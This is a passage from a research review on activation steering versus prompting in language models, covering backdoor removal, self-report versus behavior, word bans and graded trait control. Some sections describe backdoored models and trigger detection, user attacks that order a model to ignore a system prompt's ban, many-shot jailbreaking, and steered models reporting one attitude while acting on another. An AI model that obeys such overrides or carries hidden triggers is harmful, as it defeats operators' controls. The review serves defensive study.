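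Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off backdoors by steering 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They took their steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting such models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. Without that comparison, a few successes at high strength could have been mistaken for evidence that the method worked. No single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

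A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger could filter it out of the input. Finding the trigger is hard. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested several techniques, and some could flag a tampered model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained steering vectors to produce a known bad behavior, then compared those vectors with SAE features to guess what the trigger meant. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

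The contrast with evaluation awareness suggests that steering might remove a trained-in habit when training has attached the habit to a concept the model already had. This was true of Hua and colleagues' model, which had learned to react to a fictional company. Their vector came from ordinary descriptions of testing and real use, and it still worked. An arbitrary trigger isn't tied to an existing concept, so a general steering direction has nothing to act on. Instructions have the same problem, because an operator can't tell the model to ignore a phrase that nobody has identified.

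Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, because a model may still pick the right letter when its sentences no longer make sense.

### What a model does and what it reports about itself

A steered model that describes itself as cautious may take the same risks as before. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They applied the same vector at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire about risk and, in a separate conversation, while it performed a risk-taking task. They used two questionnaires and two tasks, and compared nine ways of making the vector. They counted an effect only if it exceeded what random directions produced.

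Vectors made from descriptions of a disposition, such as love of risk, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behavior in none of the 40 corresponding combinations with the tasks. Vectors made from the model's own choices in the tasks changed behavior in all 16 combinations, with a median effect 42 standard deviations beyond the random control, but had no detectable effect on the questionnaire answers. Stronger steering did not make either kind of vector change both answers and behavior.

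Only vectors made from instructions for the specific task affected both, and the effect was weak. Much of that effect came from wording. Removing 12 directions associated with particular words, mostly words about quantity, left these vectors with 32% of their effect on behavior, which was no longer distinguishable from the random control. Vectors made from the model's own choices kept 74% of theirs.

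Earlier experiments had found a similar gap between models' self-reports and their behavior using prompts alone, so steering didn't create it. Many steering vectors come from descriptions of a trait, and vectors of this kind changed the models' self-descriptions but not their risk-taking. To change a habit, an operator is better off building the vector from examples of the model acting out the habit and checking the result on the task itself.

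Kocielnik and colleagues also steered behavior and self-report at the same time, adding one vector for each. Both moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the sign of the self-report vector, the models reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model.

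## Suppressing a concept without naming it

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, forbids this by listing the creatures, including raccoons and pigeons. The ban adds the word "goblin" to the model's context in every conversation, even when goblins would not have come up.

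A ban such as "do not mention goblins" may itself put the concept of goblins into the model's activations. Later tokens may then pick up the concept through attention, along with the instruction to avoid it. Psychologists have found something similar in people, who may think of a white bear more often after someone tells them not to. With steering, the operator can push the activations away from goblins without using the word in the prompt. This is an advantage only if mentioning the word does harm and steering suppresses the concept at least as well as a ban.

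### How often a ban fails

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a ban on a word fails in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2,500 test prompts covered idioms, facts, common sense, creative descriptions and surreal scenes. Each had one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is" or "Spill the". Rana accepted a prompt only if a second model, which had not seen the intended answer, gave the same one. Rana then added a line forbidding that answer, asked Qwen to respond in one word, and drew 16 answers per prompt, or 40,000 in total.

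The ban failed more often when the model was more likely to use the word in the first place. The table's first column is the probability that the model would give the natural answer without the ban.

| Probability without the ban | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
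| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to these answers. If P₀ is the probability without the ban, the chance of a violation is

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For a word with P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and p is 6.5%. For a word with P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and p is 39%. At P₀ = 1, where the model was certain to use the word, the curve gives 45%, so the ban still works more often than it fails. Individual prompts vary widely around these averages.

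To find out why bans fail, Rana compared the banned word's probability with and without the ban. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's most likely answer still contained the word, as it did for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Among words with a probability of at least 0.8 without the ban, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word has to keep a high probability to appear in the most likely answer.

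Naming the banned word raised its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Critics of such bans worry about this effect, which was typical of failures with unlikely words. When P₀ was below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in failures, but only 62 of the 1,004 prompts in this range failed. Because successes were much more common overall, the percentages correspond to about 240 successes and 170 failures. The model therefore usually obeyed the ban even when naming the word had made it more likely.

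Most failures had a different cause. In 40% of them, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the word, and in another 33% it made little difference. Rana also tested whether the model fails because it attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The model attended more to the forbidden word in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this can't explain the failures. The paper's first version did not measure how often its proposed signs of failure appear in successes.

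The difference between success and failure arises in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28. Rana converted the activation after each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. When the banned word was strongly expected, its probability rose in both groups until about layer 25, then fell to 0.22 in successes but ended at 0.86 in failures. In the last layer, the MLP raised the word's score by 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. In failures, the ban's effect was too weak to overcome what the model had learned about the sentence.

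Rana confirmed the role of these layers by copying activations from the run without the ban into the run with it. When the ban had worked, copying at the last layer undid the suppression and raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. When the ban had failed, the same swap at layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15. In these failures, the ban had strengthened the word in the late activations, which suggests that naming the word does some harm.

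Bans are harder to follow in this test than in most real uses. The forbidden word is the correct one-word answer, so the model can't paraphrase and must either break the ban or answer badly. An assistant told not to mention goblins can use many other metaphors. Rana also studied only one model. The study had no prompt that named the word without forbidding it, so it is unclear whether the negation causes the harm or any mention of the word would do the same.

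### Rebound or mere mention

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that bans generally backfire. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt gave a topic and a ban, such as writing about farm animals without mentioning sheep, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability p of the forbidden word as the next token and expressed the rebound in bits:

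rebound = log₂ p − log₂ p(baseline)

The baseline is the average after the longest stretches of other text, when the ban should have lost most of its influence. A rebound of 3 bits means the word is eight times as likely as at the baseline, for example a probability of 0.008 instead of 0.001. The forbidden word rebounded immediately after the ban in every model except GPT-OSS-20B, where the effect was minimal or negative. Text related to the topic, such as a sentence about cows and pigs, produced the strongest rebound.

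This shows that a word is more likely soon after a ban than long after it. The same would probably be true after any sentence containing the word, since words that have just appeared in a text tend to appear again. Mann and colleagues' neutral prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word, so the experiment can't separate the effect of banning a word from the effect of mentioning it. Several of the nine models are also base models, which aren't trained to obey a ban.

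*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) made the missing comparison by giving Llama-3.1-8B several versions of prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment." One version added nothing, one asked the model to include a white bear, one told it not to mention a white bear, and one banned the animal by describing it without naming it. For 17 concepts, the researchers trained linear probes to detect the concept in the model's activations.

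The concept was most readable when the prompt asked for it, less so when the prompt banned it, and much less so when the prompt didn't mention it. The first two were close in layer 1, where the probe's score, with activations averaged over all tokens, was 0.76 for a request, 0.79 for a ban and 0.16 for neither. But activations that early mostly reflect which words are in the prompt. At the prompt's last token, where the model is about to answer, the effect of a ban peaked in layer 3 and then faded, while the effect of a request persisted into the later layers.

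Banning a concept therefore puts it into the activations, as critics say, but generally less strongly than an ordinary mention does. There was no general rebound of the kind the white bear comparison suggests. A concept can also be readable from the activations without affecting the answer much, as the linear probes in AxBench showed.

Banning a concept in the prompt changed the answers little. Ramnauth and Scassellati found the concept's name in 48% of answers when the prompt asked for it, 10% when the prompt didn't mention it and none when the prompt banned it. They excluded rule-breaking answers from some of their analyses, so the zero is weaker evidence if they did this before counting. Answers written under a ban were closer in meaning to the concept than answers to prompts that didn't mention it, but by only 0.012 on a similarity measure. For example, when the prompt banned self-harm,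 the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

Steering vectors provide more evidence that an instruction to avoid a concept also introduces it. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tried to make a vector for avoiding a particular word by taking the difference in mean activations between requests with and without an instruction to leave the word out. Adding the vector made the word more likely, because the subtraction had captured the word's presence more strongly than the instruction to avoid it.

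One way to suppress a word is to make a vector from the instruction to include it, then subtract that vector from the model's activations. In tests, this reduced the word's use both with and without a written ban. In one case, the user asked for the steps to document something in a business program and told the model not to use the word "step". Without steering, the model still wrote "By following these steps", but with steering it wrote "this comprehensive guide" instead. The method needs a separate vector for each word, although 20 example requests were enough to make one. An operator who already has a written ban can use steering to strengthen it.

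### Removing a direction

Instead of subtracting the same vector from every activation, an operator can remove only as much of the direction as each activation contains. For a direction w, this replaces the activation h with

h' = h − [max(0, h · w) / (w · w)] w

The dot product h · w measures how far h points along w. If it is negative, the formula leaves h alone.

Suppose w is (1, 1) and an activation h is (5, 1). Then h · w is 6 and w · w is 2, so the formula subtracts 3w and leaves (2, −2). The dot product of (2, −2) and w is 0, so no component along w remains. An activation of (−3, 1) has a negative dot product with w, −2, so the formula leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 3w from every activation would also turn (5, 1) into (2, −2), but it would turn (−3, 1) into (−6, −2), a large change to a token unrelated to the concept.

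Removal takes out only the component along w, so it misses any part of the concept that the model represents in another way. Later layers may also add the concept back, particularly if the user keeps asking for it. Subtraction with a large coefficient can make the component along w negative, so later layers would have to add more to restore the concept.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this formula to train vectors that can both add and suppress a concept. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains on requests that each have two answers, one that contains the concept and one that doesn't. They adjust w so that the model prefers the answer with the concept when they add w, and the plain answer when they remove it. In their suppression tests, however, they subtracted the vector with a tuned coefficient instead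 of using the removal formula. The results are therefore evidence about subtraction, and removal might do better or worse.

### Steering against a written ban

In the first test, Wu and colleagues rewrote ordinary requests so that each asked for an AxBench concept, then tried to keep the concept out of the answers. For the prompting method, GPT-4o-mini wrote a system prompt, placed before the request, that told the model to avoid anything related to the concept. The researchers scored the answers as in AxBench but reversed the concept score, so an answer with no trace of the concept got 2 instead of 0. The table gives the overall scores for Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) and Gemma-3 (12B and 27B).

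| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| RePS vector | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Vector trained only on answers with the concept | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |

Prompting did best in every column, even though the prompt named the concept it banned and the user was asking for that concept. If naming a concept seriously hurt suppression, the effect should have appeared in these results. RePS improved on the simpler way of training the vector only in the two larger models.

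The second test used 20 rules about form, such as writing only in capital letters, answering in Spanish or including at least four hashtags. The aim was again to stop the model from doing these things, and scripts checked whether it had. This time the user's text also attacked the ban. It asked for the forbidden form and ordered the model to ignore any instruction against it. Wu and colleagues tried placing the system prompt before and after the user's text. They also ran the same rules without the attack, with these results for the larger models:

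| Method | 12B, no attack | 12B, attack | 27B, no attack | 27B, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the request | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the request | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

Under attack, steering scored far higher than either prompt. The usual summary, that prompting suppresses better in ordinary use (1.258 to 1.031 on the 27B model) and steering suppresses better under attack (0.734 to 0.275), combines results from different sets of concepts. On the 20 rules used in the attack, steering already led the prompt placed before the request by 0.186 points without an attack, and the attack increased that lead to 0.459. Roughly 40% of the lead under attack therefore comes from the choice of rules or from how well each method had been set up. Wu and colleagues used the run without the attack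 to choose the steering coefficient, and the prompts had no comparable tuning.

The remaining increase is good evidence that steering is more robust to this attack. On the 27B model, the attack lowered the prompt's score by 0.499 and the vector's by 0.226. Prompts also became more vulnerable as the models grew. With the system prompt first, the prompt's score under attack fell from 0.774 on the 2B model, close to the best vector's 0.808, to 0.275 on the 27B model. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model better at following instructions is also better at following the user's instruction to ignore the earlier ones. A vector isn't an instruction, so the user can't tell the model to disregard it.

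The poor result for the prompt placed last depends on the wording of the attack. The published example is an instruction to ignore "all the following instructions" against the forbidden form, which directly targets a ban that comes after it. Wu and colleagues also tried many-shot jailbreaking, which filled the prompt with up to 200 invented questions and answers that broke the rule. Against this attack on the 12B model, steering did much better than a system prompt placed before the examples, but only about as well as one placed after them.

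A drawback of the later position is that the model often repeated the system prompt in its answer. In one case, the 27B model's answer opened with a promise to use only lowercase, followed by an explanation that its instructions didn't allow capitals. An operator who doesn't mind this can get similar protection against many-shot attacks without access to the activations. Wu and colleagues also joined the system prompt directly to the user's text, and didn't test a model trained to give the operator's instructions priority, which might resist both attacks better.

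Steering also suppressed some rules better than others. On the 12B model, it worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language, which the model seldom produces unless asked. It worked less well against the past tense, the passive voice and blank lines between paragraphs, which are common in ordinary text. In one successful case, the user's prompt was in capitals and asked for a guide to wrapping a present, also written only in capitals. The steered model introduced its guide as "using all capital letters" but wrote it with normal capitalization.

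### Rewording the ban

If naming a banned word makes the model more likely to use it, the easiest fix is to write the ban without naming the word. Rana suggests forbidding a category ("Do not mention any cities"), saying what to do instead ("Use only general geographic terms") or hinting at the word with a rhyme. Rana didn't test any of these and expects them to help only in the minority of failures where naming the word made it more likely. They would do little when the model gives the word a high probability for other reasons.

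The description-only bans in Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment come closest to testing whether a prompt can suppress a concept without naming it. One prohibited mentioning or alluding to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. The concept was still readable from the activations in Llama, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and the answers drifted toward it by 0.012, the same amount as under a direct ban. This isn't surprising, since a description that identifies a white bear has to evoke the concept. Neither kind of ban produced any explicit mentions, so the experiment can't show whether a description would help where a direct ban fails. A positive instruction, such as describing only the plants and the ice, avoids identifying the bear at all, but the experiment didn't include one.

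### Blocking the word

An operator who wants to keep out a particular word can also block it when the software picks the next token. This requires control over the choice of tokens, but not access to the activations. The simplest version sets the probability of certain tokens to zero, which can block many other words too, because tokens are often pieces of words. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". Blocking the first token also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. When they blocked 8,000 overused words and phrases this way in Gemma-3-12B, a judge's score for writing quality fell to 28 out of 100.

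Their alternative waits until the whole forbidden word or phrase has appeared, goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again. The new probability is

p(new) = p(old) × 10^(−10s)

where s sets the strength of the ban from 0 to 1. With s = 0.1, the probability falls to a tenth. If "tapestry" had a probability of 0.3 and an alternative had 0.2, "tapestry" drops to 0.03 and the alternative will usually win. If the user asked for an essay on tapestries, the word might have 0.9 and the next best only 0.02, so "tapestry" stays ahead at 0.09. Paech and colleagues suppressed all 8,000 patterns without any loss of quality, but generation ran 69% to 96% slower because the model kept having to go back. They also fine-tuned the model on the sampler's corrections, which removed most of the patterns without the slowdown but changed the weights.

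In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) directly compared a written ban, blocking and steering on 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using a list of related words. The written ban listed the forbidden words and excluded words with the same root. The researchers tried two kinds of blocking, one that used a fixed list of tokens and one that backtracked when a forbidden word appeared. For steering, they left the forbidden words out of the prompt. They picked the SAE feature that was most active on each forbidden word, averaged the features' directions and steered away from the average.

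The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4B. A description followed the rules if it contained none of the forbidden words, their relatives, or the target word. The last column gives the percentage of descriptions for which the same model, acting as the guesser, ranked the start of the target word among its ten best guesses.

| Method | Followed the rules | Used a forbidden word exactly | Target in the top ten guesses |
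|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 52.1% | 24.7% |
| Written ban | 91.2% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Blocking a fixed list of tokens | 98.5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Blocking by going back | 96.4% | 0% | 17.0% |
| SAE steering | 55.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% |

Steering was the only one of these methods that acted on the concept without putting the forbidden words in the prompt or on a block list, and it did much worse than the other three. About 45% of the steered descriptions that people read also switched out of Italian at some point, compared with 6% for blocking and none for the written ban.

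Steered descriptions were easier to guess than those written under a ban, but this may only be because steering often let the forbidden words through. Those words are probably the best clues, since the model found descriptions with no ban the easiest to guess. Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering preserves useful associations. Blocking is a fairer comparison because it let none of the forbidden words through, and it still led to more correct guesses than the written ban. Human players showed the same advantage, guessing 38% of targets with blocking, 31% with steering and 23% with the written ban.

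This experiment used a weak steering method. It chose features because they responded to the forbidden word, and Arad and colleagues found that such features are often poor at changing what a model writes. It also steered at only one layer, about 85% of the way through the model. A trained vector like those from RePS might do considerably better, though it would need training for every forbidden word on every card.

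Letting the model reason first improved compliance with the written ban more than changing the method did. Under the ban, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on 72.2% of cards when it answered immediately and on 97.4% when it could reason first. With reasoning, blocking did worse than the ban, at 92.3% for the fixed list and 87.1% for going back, mostly because the model gave away the target word when its preferred clues were unavailable. gpt-oss-20b was also the exception to the rebound that Mann and colleagues reported. Naming the forbidden words seems to help more than it hurts when a model can plan its answer.

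Blocking also works only on words that someone can list. A model that can't write "Paris" can still write "the French capital", and a longer list causes more damage or delay. The realistic options for keeping out a whole subject are a ban in the prompt and a steering vector. The RePS results suggest that the ban works better unless users are trying to override it.

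## Setting how strongly a trait shows

Operators often want a moderate amount of a trait. A company might want its assistant to sound slightly formal, or to be more encouraging with beginners than with experts. In a prompt, the operator has to describe the amount, with a word such as "slightly" or a number such as "formality: 2/7". With steering, the operator changes the coefficient, which can take any value. An operator can raise it from 1.2 to 1.3, a difference few people could put into words.

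A good graded control has four properties. Raising the setting always gives more of the trait, equal steps give equal increases, the range runs from almost none of the trait to a great deal, and the text stays coherent throughout. A control can have only some of these. For example, if its five settings give trait scores of 10, 11, 12, 90 and 91 out of 100, the scores always rise and cover a wide range, but an operator can't get a score of 50.

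### Why even steps in the coefficient give uneven results

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no, and "yes" shows the trait. If p is the probability of "yes", the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose also that the model starts at log-odds of −2 and that each unit of the coefficient α adds 1:

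log-odds = −2 + α

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of "yes" | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

As the coefficient rises in steps of 1, the probability rises unevenly, by 15, 23, 23 and 15 percentage points. On a question where the log-odds start at −6, the same five coefficients give probabilities of 0.2%, 0.7%, 2%, 5% and 12%, so a coefficient that makes the trait common on one question may hardly bring it out on another.

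A 50% chance of "yes" also differs from a trait at half strength, because the model still gives a full "yes" half the time. Longer text involves hundreds of choices, so a moderate push may produce a mixture of formal and casual wording that reads as mildly formal. A coefficient may therefore adjust a trait more smoothly over a page of text than on a single question.

### Worked examples and coefficients as shifts in the same odds

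Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that real models follow a curve of this shape. They describe a model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it is playing a psychopath. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, divides the log-odds of such a belief into two parts:

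log-odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before any evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the concept explains the evidence than its absence does. In this account, in-context examples add evidence, while steering changes the prior. If the model represents the concept along a single direction, a push along that direction adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. The full formula is

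log-odds = b + kα + γN^(1−δ)

where b is the model's starting inclination, k is the effect of one unit of the coefficient, and N is the number of examples. The number γ sets how much the examples count, and δ makes later ones count for less than earlier ones.

In the yes-or-no case above, b is −2 and k is 1. If γ and δ are both 0.5, then N examples add half the square root of N. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach 50%. With α = 1 it needs 4, and with α = −1 it needs 36.

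Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. They showed the model up to 128 questions with answers that fit the persona, then asked it similar questions about whether it would say various statements. They also steered it with a difference-in-means vector at a range of strengths. The fitted formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

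The number of examples is therefore also a graded control, although it takes only whole numbers and lengthens the prompt. The two controls affect each other. With many examples in the prompt, the persona was near its maximum at every coefficient, so steering had little further effect. Near the 50% point, a small change in either control could switch the persona on.

The formula describes averages over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee an even response on any one of them. It covers only concepts that are either present or absent, and it fails when the coefficient is large. The curve held between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect in some cases.

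Mishra and colleagues' finding that added examples move the activations away from the steered ones doesn't contradict the formula, which predicts only the answers.

### Asking for an amount in words or numbers

Degree words in a prompt can produce many levels of a trait. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used qualifiers from survey scales, such as "very" and "extremely", to ask for nine levels of each of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). On a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the median was just over 1.1 at the lowest level and between 4.22 and 4.78 at the highest, which covers most of the range. But these scores are self-reports, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that a steering vector can change a model's self-reports without changing its behavior.

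In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) prompted three instruction-tuned models to write text showing traits such as humor and politeness at five levels, from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 then compared the texts in pairs and judged which showed more of the trait. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the judged order matches the requested order exactly and 0.9 when two neighboring levels are swapped. The table gives the results for stories. The first figure in each cell is for a prompt that set only that trait, and the second is for a prompt that also set another trait.

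| Trait | Llama 3.2-11B | Gemma 3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 0.81, 0.36 | 0.95, 0.81 | 0.92, 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.80, 0.59 | 0.97, 0.69 | 0.93, 0.85 |
| Clarity | 0.45, −0.01 | 0.92, 0.35 | 0.89, 0.74 |
| Politeness | 0.84, 0.71 | 0.98, 0.86 | 0.96, 0.95 |

When only one trait was set, Gemma and Qwen put its levels in nearly perfect order. Clarity was harder to control in other kinds of writing, and its score fell to 0.15 when Gemma turned structured data into text. Setting a second trait lowered every score in the table, though only slightly for humor and politeness on Qwen.

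A rank correlation measures only order, so settings that gave trait scores of 10, 11, 12, 90 and 91 would have a perfect correlation. These results are good evidence that a stronger request gives more of a trait, but they are not evidence that the trait increases by the same amount at each step.

A verbal scale can also change the kind of trait along with its degree. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) used two types of scale. One put different qualifiers before the same adjective, as in "a little bit angry" and "very angry". The other was a handwritten list with phrases such as "slightly relaxed" and "extremely enraged", and rage differs from anger in kind as well as degree.

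This is a drawback for an operator who wants to change only the amount of formality, but it helps one who wants a particular kind of mild formality, such as that of a note between colleagues. A coefficient only scales what the vector contains, and vectors work poorly for specific targets. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, difference-in-means on Gemma-2-9B scored 2.76 out of 4 for the most general version of a behavior and 0.07 for the most specific. Scores for the trained RePS vectors fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting averaged about 3 across all levels of detail.

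### A slider that works on output probabilities

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of a numerical control outperforming a numerical prompt. Its system turns phrases in a prompt, such as "in a formal tone", into sliders. The sliders look like activation steering to the user, but they change the model's output probabilities rather than its activations.

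For each possible next token, the software compares the probability with the phrase in the prompt to the probability without it:

F = log p(with the phrase) − log p(without it)

It then multiplies this difference by the slider's value, λ:

log p(new) = log p(without it) + λF

Suppose adding the phrase "in an enthusiastic tone" triples the probability of the word "exciting", from 0.02 to 0.06. Setting λ to 0 gives 0.02, and setting it to 1 gives 0.06, the same as the ordinary prompt. Setting it to 2 triples the probability again to 0.18, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The slider λ therefore amplifies or weakens the effect of a prompt. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, and using one slider triples the number of times the model runs for each token.

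Zhang and colleagues tested a steering method on Qwen3-8B with 35 style attributes, setting up to three at a time, and compared it with prompts such as "formality: 2/7". A judge rated each attribute in the text from 1 to 7, and they measured how much the rating rose with each step up in the setting. With perfect calibration, it would rise by 1 point per step. The average rise was 0.576 points with steering and 0.306 with the numeric prompts, and steering produced the larger rise on 30 of the 35 attributes. For "tense", the rating rose by 0.99 points per step with steering and 0.10 with prompts. Prompts did better on the other five attributes, including "friendly" and "generous". Raising the steering setting for "generous" made the text slightly less generous.

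A steeper average response can still come from uneven steps in the effect. Zhang and colleagues spaced the seven levels evenly from λ = −10 to λ = 10, about 3.33 apart, so level 4 was the model without the phrase (λ = 0) and level 5 was λ = 3.33. They found that the effect stopped growing at about λ = 3.33, so most of the increase above the midpoint came from a single step. In the finished system, they limited the slider to 0 to 3, in steps of 0.5, but the slopes don't show how evenly the effect grows across those smaller steps.

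Twelve people also used the system to reproduce sample texts, matching an average of 3.61 of four target features, compared with 3.31 with ordinary prompts. The system also had menus and switches, so the sliders may account for only part of the difference. The experiments show that numbers inside a prompt are a weak control on this model and that a control outside the prompt can do better, but not whether a steering vector would.

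### Steering strength in written summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered activations with difference-in-means vectors to change properties of summaries of news articles and other texts. They compared several steering coefficients with prompts that encouraged or discouraged each property. The table gives their results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Higher numbers mean more positive sentiment, more focus on the chosen topic, text that is harder to read and more toxic language. The reading vector pushes toward simpler text.

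| Property | α = −2 | α = −1 | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 | Discouraging prompt | Encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Topic focus | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 | 7.19 | 5.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

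Sentiment comes closest to changing evenly with steering strength (α). It rises by 0.25, 0.22 and 0.28 in the first three steps, then by 0.59 in the last. Reading difficulty falls until α = 1 and then rises again. Toxicity doesn't change until α = 2. Braun and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses it until steering is strong enough to also badly degrade the text.

On this small model, steering changed sentiment and topic more than the prompts did, but the prompt asking for less readability made the summaries harder to read than any steering coefficient did. On larger models, the two methods had about equally strong effects, and the prompts caused almost no loss of quality. The prompts asked only for more or less of each property, so the comparison doesn't show how well words like "slightly" or "very" would have worked.

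Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. On Gemma 3 12B, a coefficient of 0.5 with an encouraging prompt changed sentiment about as much as a coefficient of 1.5 without one. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts something like this, since a smaller coefficient is enough when the prompt already shifts the log-odds. This also means that the coefficient has to be retuned whenever the prompt changes.

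### The limits of the usable range

A coefficient has no upper limit, but its useful range can be narrow. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on their 50 behaviors. As the coefficient increased, the average trait score followed an inverted U, rising and then falling. At the largest coefficients, coherence and relevance approached zero. The same trait score can therefore come from a low coefficient with coherent text or a high one with incoherent text.

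The peak came at different coefficients for different behaviors. Personality and misalignment traits began to decline at lower coefficients, while a few formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples tolerated higher coefficients. Bas and Novak attribute this to larger samples being more stable, but they also found that the vector, which is the difference between the two average activations, got shorter as they added examples. The same coefficient steers less strongly with a shorter vector, which may explain part of the result.

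A simplified calculation shows why strong steering ruins text. Suppose the next word can be "walk", "pleasant" or "happy", with scores of 4, 2 and 0. A vector for cheerfulness adds nothing to the score for "walk", α to the score for "pleasant" and 2α to the score for "happy".

| α | "walk" | "pleasant" | "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

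As the steering coefficient increases, the mild word "pleasant" becomes more likely and then less likely again, while "happy" eventually takes nearly all the probability. If the same happens at the next position, the model writes "happy happy". *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how the probability of each next token changes with the coefficient. It finds that unrelated tokens start becoming less likely while the target tokens are still becoming more likely, which helps steering stay on the target concept.

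Braun and colleagues found that strong steering degraded the output in two stages. At coefficients above 2 or below −2, the model first invented facts to suit the steering. At more extreme values, it repeated words associated with the vector. The first stage is harder to notice because a summary with invented facts can still be fluent. Steering for sentiment caused more invented facts than steering for readability. Larger models maintained their quality at strengths that badly degraded smaller ones.

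Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tried to build a better scale by using graded trait scores instead of examples with and without a trait. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then fitted a direction that predicted the characters' trait scores from the model's activations.

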